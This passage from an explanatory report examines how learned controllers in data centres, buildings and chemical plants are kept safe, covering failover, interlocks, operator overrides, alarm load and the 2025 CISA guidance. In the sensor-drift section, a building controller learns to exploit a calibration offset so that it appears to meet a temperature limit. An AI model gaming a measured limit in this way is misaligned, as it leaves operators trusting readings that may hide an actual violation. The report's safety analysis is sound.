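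Google's system included automatic failover, smooth transfer of control and an operator override. In the building trials, the old controller took over again if the learned one violated a constraint by more than a permitted amount or found no acceptable action. The research team or Trane, the building-management company that ran the old system, could also switch the learned controller off, but only Trane could switch it back on. This is a useful precaution because somebody has to look at what happened before the learned controller returns.

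### Staged extension and review

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses amine, a chemical solvent, to remove acid gases from natural gas, and steam to regenerate the solvent. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that Yokogawa trained several learned controllers in a simulator, introduced them step by step across sections of the unit, and then connected them to the existing control system, with the plant's interlocks still in place.

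A controller's good record in one section of a plant is limited evidence about how it will do in another. ENEOS Materials, which now owns the Yokkaichi plant, wants to use the same method in its polymerisation plant and expects this to be difficult. Polymerisation reactions usually give off heat and can run away, as in the simulated reactor that Durkin and colleagues studied. Years of keeping a column's liquid level steady would be little evidence of how well the method handles that danger.

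The Yokkaichi record is still short for a safety claim. The first continuous run lasted 35 days, or 840 hours. Even if the controller never failed in that time, the rule of three would only show with 95% confidence that it fails at most once every 280 hours on average. A full year without failures would lower that bound to one failure every 2,920 hours, or about four months. Neither result would support the 100% reliability that a plant employee reported to Yokogawa.

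Counting a controller's operating hours also requires knowing which version was running. Yokogawa (2023) states that the same control model could still be used after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa later reported that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. The old version may still have worked, and the engineers may have replaced it with a better one. Either way, the 35 days before the shutdown are weaker evidence about the new version.

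The controller changed much more often in the building trials. Luo and colleagues retrained it every day on all the data collected so far, and the equipment's own control software also changed several times during the experiment. A full safety review every day would have been impractical. The constraints and the return to the old controller were separate from the networks, so retraining at least could not change them.

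### What the deployments measured

The building trials offer the best evidence of savings. At each site, the learned controller and the old one ran on alternate days for three months, and Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads. Engineers had tuned the old controller beforehand, so the baseline wasn't a neglected system. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. The analysis left out the two hours after each handover, so these figures exclude any extra energy used because of the changeover.

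Both trials took place in seasons between warm and cool weather, and the savings were smaller when the weather was hot and the load high. The researchers came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, so the evaluation was not independent. Even so, the alternating days make it much more informative than a comparison with a plant's past performance.

Most of the other savings figures come from that weaker kind of comparison. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over historical performance grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months of direct control at Google. Evonik's 6% is the difference between results before and after the dashboard was introduced. Yokogawa reports that Yokkaichi used 40% less steam than operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level. At Fadhili, preliminary results show 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. Weather, feed composition or maintenance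 could explain part of these changes, and none of the figures comes from an independent test.

The deployments also differ in what "safe" meant and what evidence supported it.

| Deployment | Meaning of "safe" | What the learned program could not touch | Safety evidence reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Staying inside limits, with the old rules as backup | Local limits and the operators' override | No counts of violations or failovers |
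| Building trials | Staying inside limits about as well as the old controller | Building safety checks, number and order of chillers | Rates of keeping the 24 limits on sensor readings |
| Yokkaichi | Staying inside limits, with independent interlocks | Interlocks and emergency shutdown | "No problems were observed", without counts of interventions |
| Fadhili | Staying inside limits, with independent interlocks | The plant's safety and interlock functions | No counts of trips or alarms |
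| Evonik | Product within specification, after human review | Every setting, unless an operator acted | None beyond product quality |
| Engine test bench | Staying inside limits found by experiment | Actions the monitor rejected | Safe learning on a test engine, with no savings claim |
| DIII-D tokamak | Keeping control of the plasma | Heating and other systems outside the magnetic coils | Nine successful discharges, with no improvement claimed |

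None of these accounts relies on a proof about the whole plant. Several report percentage savings but give no rates for safety-related events such as trips, overrides or returns to the old controller. The savings are not evidence of safety, because a plant can use less steam while needing its shutdown system more often.

The building trials are an exception because they compared how often each controller kept sensor readings within limits. The learned controller did about as well as the old one, and both sometimes violated limits that turned out to be too tight. These results support the claim that the learned controller is no worse at staying within those limits, but not an absolute claim of safety.

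These successes don't mean that learned control has become common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the building work as two field experiments and finds no evidence of a broad, lasting rollout. It also doesn't count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. Both programs learned from data, so whether they are called reinforcement learning makes little difference to their safety.

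### The joint guidance of December 2025

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and security agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, covers testing, oversight and failsafes, and much of its advice resembles what these plants already do.

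It asks operators to begin testing on equipment built for that purpose. Early tests can use simple simulations, while later ones should include real hardware outside production. A system should move into the live plant for further trials only after enough of this testing. Luo and colleagues could not have followed this sequence closely because they had no accurate simulator.

In the section on oversight, the agencies ask owners to list every AI component and everything that depends on it, log inputs and outputs, and set thresholds for safe behaviour. They also ask that people take part in decisions, especially critical ones. They urge particular caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. In the tank, a controller that switches off the cooling at 7 degrees can let the temperature rise past 10 in the third minute, so an operator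 who checks the screen every five minutes may notice too late.

The guidance therefore suggests safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and planned points at which a person must intervene. It also advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. At Yokkaichi, by contrast, operators basically only had to monitor the 35-day run. Whether monitoring satisfies the guidance depends on whether operators can recognise a problem and have enough time to act.

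The agencies want AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations. Owners should update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways the plant can fail and how to bypass or replace the AI. They should also set thresholds for returning to a conventional system, as the building trials did. The guidance leaves the values to each owner, who knows the plant and must justify them.

It is stricter about large language models. The agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false information. Their examples place predictive machine learning close to the equipment and language models mostly in business systems, perhaps working on exported plant data. A language model could still summarise records or draft advice under this guidance. The model in the SABIC simulation could switch on protective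 components and shut down the plant, which is much closer to what the agencies advise against.

### Operator skill and alarm load

The fallback for a learned controller is often a human operator. Before the learned controller arrived at Yokkaichi, operators adjusted the two valves by hand because no automatic controller could do the job. Employees there said they could stop the AI and return to normal operation, which for these valves depended on the operators' skill. Yokogawa counts the end of manual adjustment as a safety benefit because it reduces workload and human error, but it also removes the daily practice that makes a manual fallback reliable.

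CISA and its partners warn that reliance on AI may erode these skills, but they cite no plant data. Aviation offers some evidence. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the usual displays. Plant operators might likewise remember how to move a valve but struggle to work out how to adjust the column.

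Operators find it harder to judge when to take over from a controller that behaves in unfamiliar ways. During the first 35 days at Yokkaichi, operators telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not considered. They later became comfortable with it, perhaps because they understood its methods better or only because nothing had gone wrong. A plant should establish beforehand that operators may switch the controller off without asking.

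Remote operation also limits how staff can check AI output. In an article for POWER, Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy writes that human operators must retain final authority over industrial AI. His main example is Yggdrasil, a group of three Norwegian oil and gas platforms due to start production in 2027. Two of the platforms will normally have nobody on board. CISA suggests that staff check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. Operators in a control room in Stavanger can't feel whether an offshore pump is vibrating, so they will depend more on instruments.

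Too many alarms can also make human oversight ineffective. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales. No learned controller was involved, but a poorly designed monitor for one could add to the number of alarms operators have to handle in an emergency.

A monitor that checks the tank every minute and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks would produce about 526 false alarms a year. If the tank has five real faults a year and the monitor detects them all, more than 99% of its alarms are false. The agencies ask owners to compare false alarms with real events in this way. Waiting for an alarm to persist for several minutes would remove many false ones, but a fault in the tank may leave only those minutes to respond.

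### Drift and idle fallbacks

Sensor drift was a practical problem in the building trials. Luo and colleagues found cases in which a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared water supply. The supply temperature had a limit of 45°F, so the controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for poor calibration, which it was if the supply sensor was right. If that sensor was reading low, the water was warmer than the limit allowed, and the controller had learned a setting that met the limit only because of the sensor's error.

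Dirt and mineral scale gradually reduce a chiller's performance, and cleaning restores it at once. A controller that retrains daily can adapt to such changes, but it may also learn to treat a slow fault as normal. Engineers should keep some checks that don't change with retraining, such as regularly comparing the temperature sensors with a freshly calibrated thermometer.

An unused fallback can also deteriorate. Suppose the tank's old loop develops a fault once in ten years on average, and engineers discover it only when they use the loop. If they test the loop once a year, it will be faulty about 5% of the times the plant needs it, compared with about 0.03% if it runs every second day.

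The building trials happened to provide this kind of test, because the old controller ran on alternate days for a fair comparison. A plant that has finished its trial could keep part of the benefit by scheduling regular days under the old controller. These days would also give operators practice and provide new data for the comparison. If they came once a month, the owner would lose only a small share of the savings.

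### What the precautions cost

Some engineers think this caution gives up much of the benefit. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that Google deliberately kept its program within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety and reliability. Luo and colleagues found that conflicting constraints sometimes left their program with no permitted action. Several times, the old controller took actions that the learned one would have chosen but was forbidden to take, so the learned controller was operating under stricter limits than the old one.

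A learned controller's most valuable actions may lie outside the settings operators are familiar with. At Yokkaichi, the controller moved valves in ways that surprised the operators, and a rule that allowed only movements operators had made before would have blocked them.

None of these accounts compares the same controller under wide and narrow limits, so the size of the loss is unknown. Google's savings of around 40% in advisory mode and 30% under direct control don't establish it, because the two figures may be based on different measures and baselines. Owners can recover some of the loss by reviewing constraints, as Luo and colleagues did when they worked with Trane to relax those that were unnecessarily tight.

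The precautions also differ in cost. Separate interlocks don't reduce daily savings as long as the plant stays within their trip limits, and smooth transfer costs little once engineers have built it. Human approval of every action takes time every day, and a narrow operating range reduces income every hour. An owner who needs to save money should look first at the approval process and the operating range, and leave the interlocks alone.

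The possible losses also help explain why many operators accept the cost. Koch writes that one misstep during the start-up or shutdown of an offshore field can lose as much as a week of production, which is about 2% of a year's output. If a learned controller raised output by 1% but caused one such loss every two years, almost all of the gain would disappear, even if nobody was hurt.
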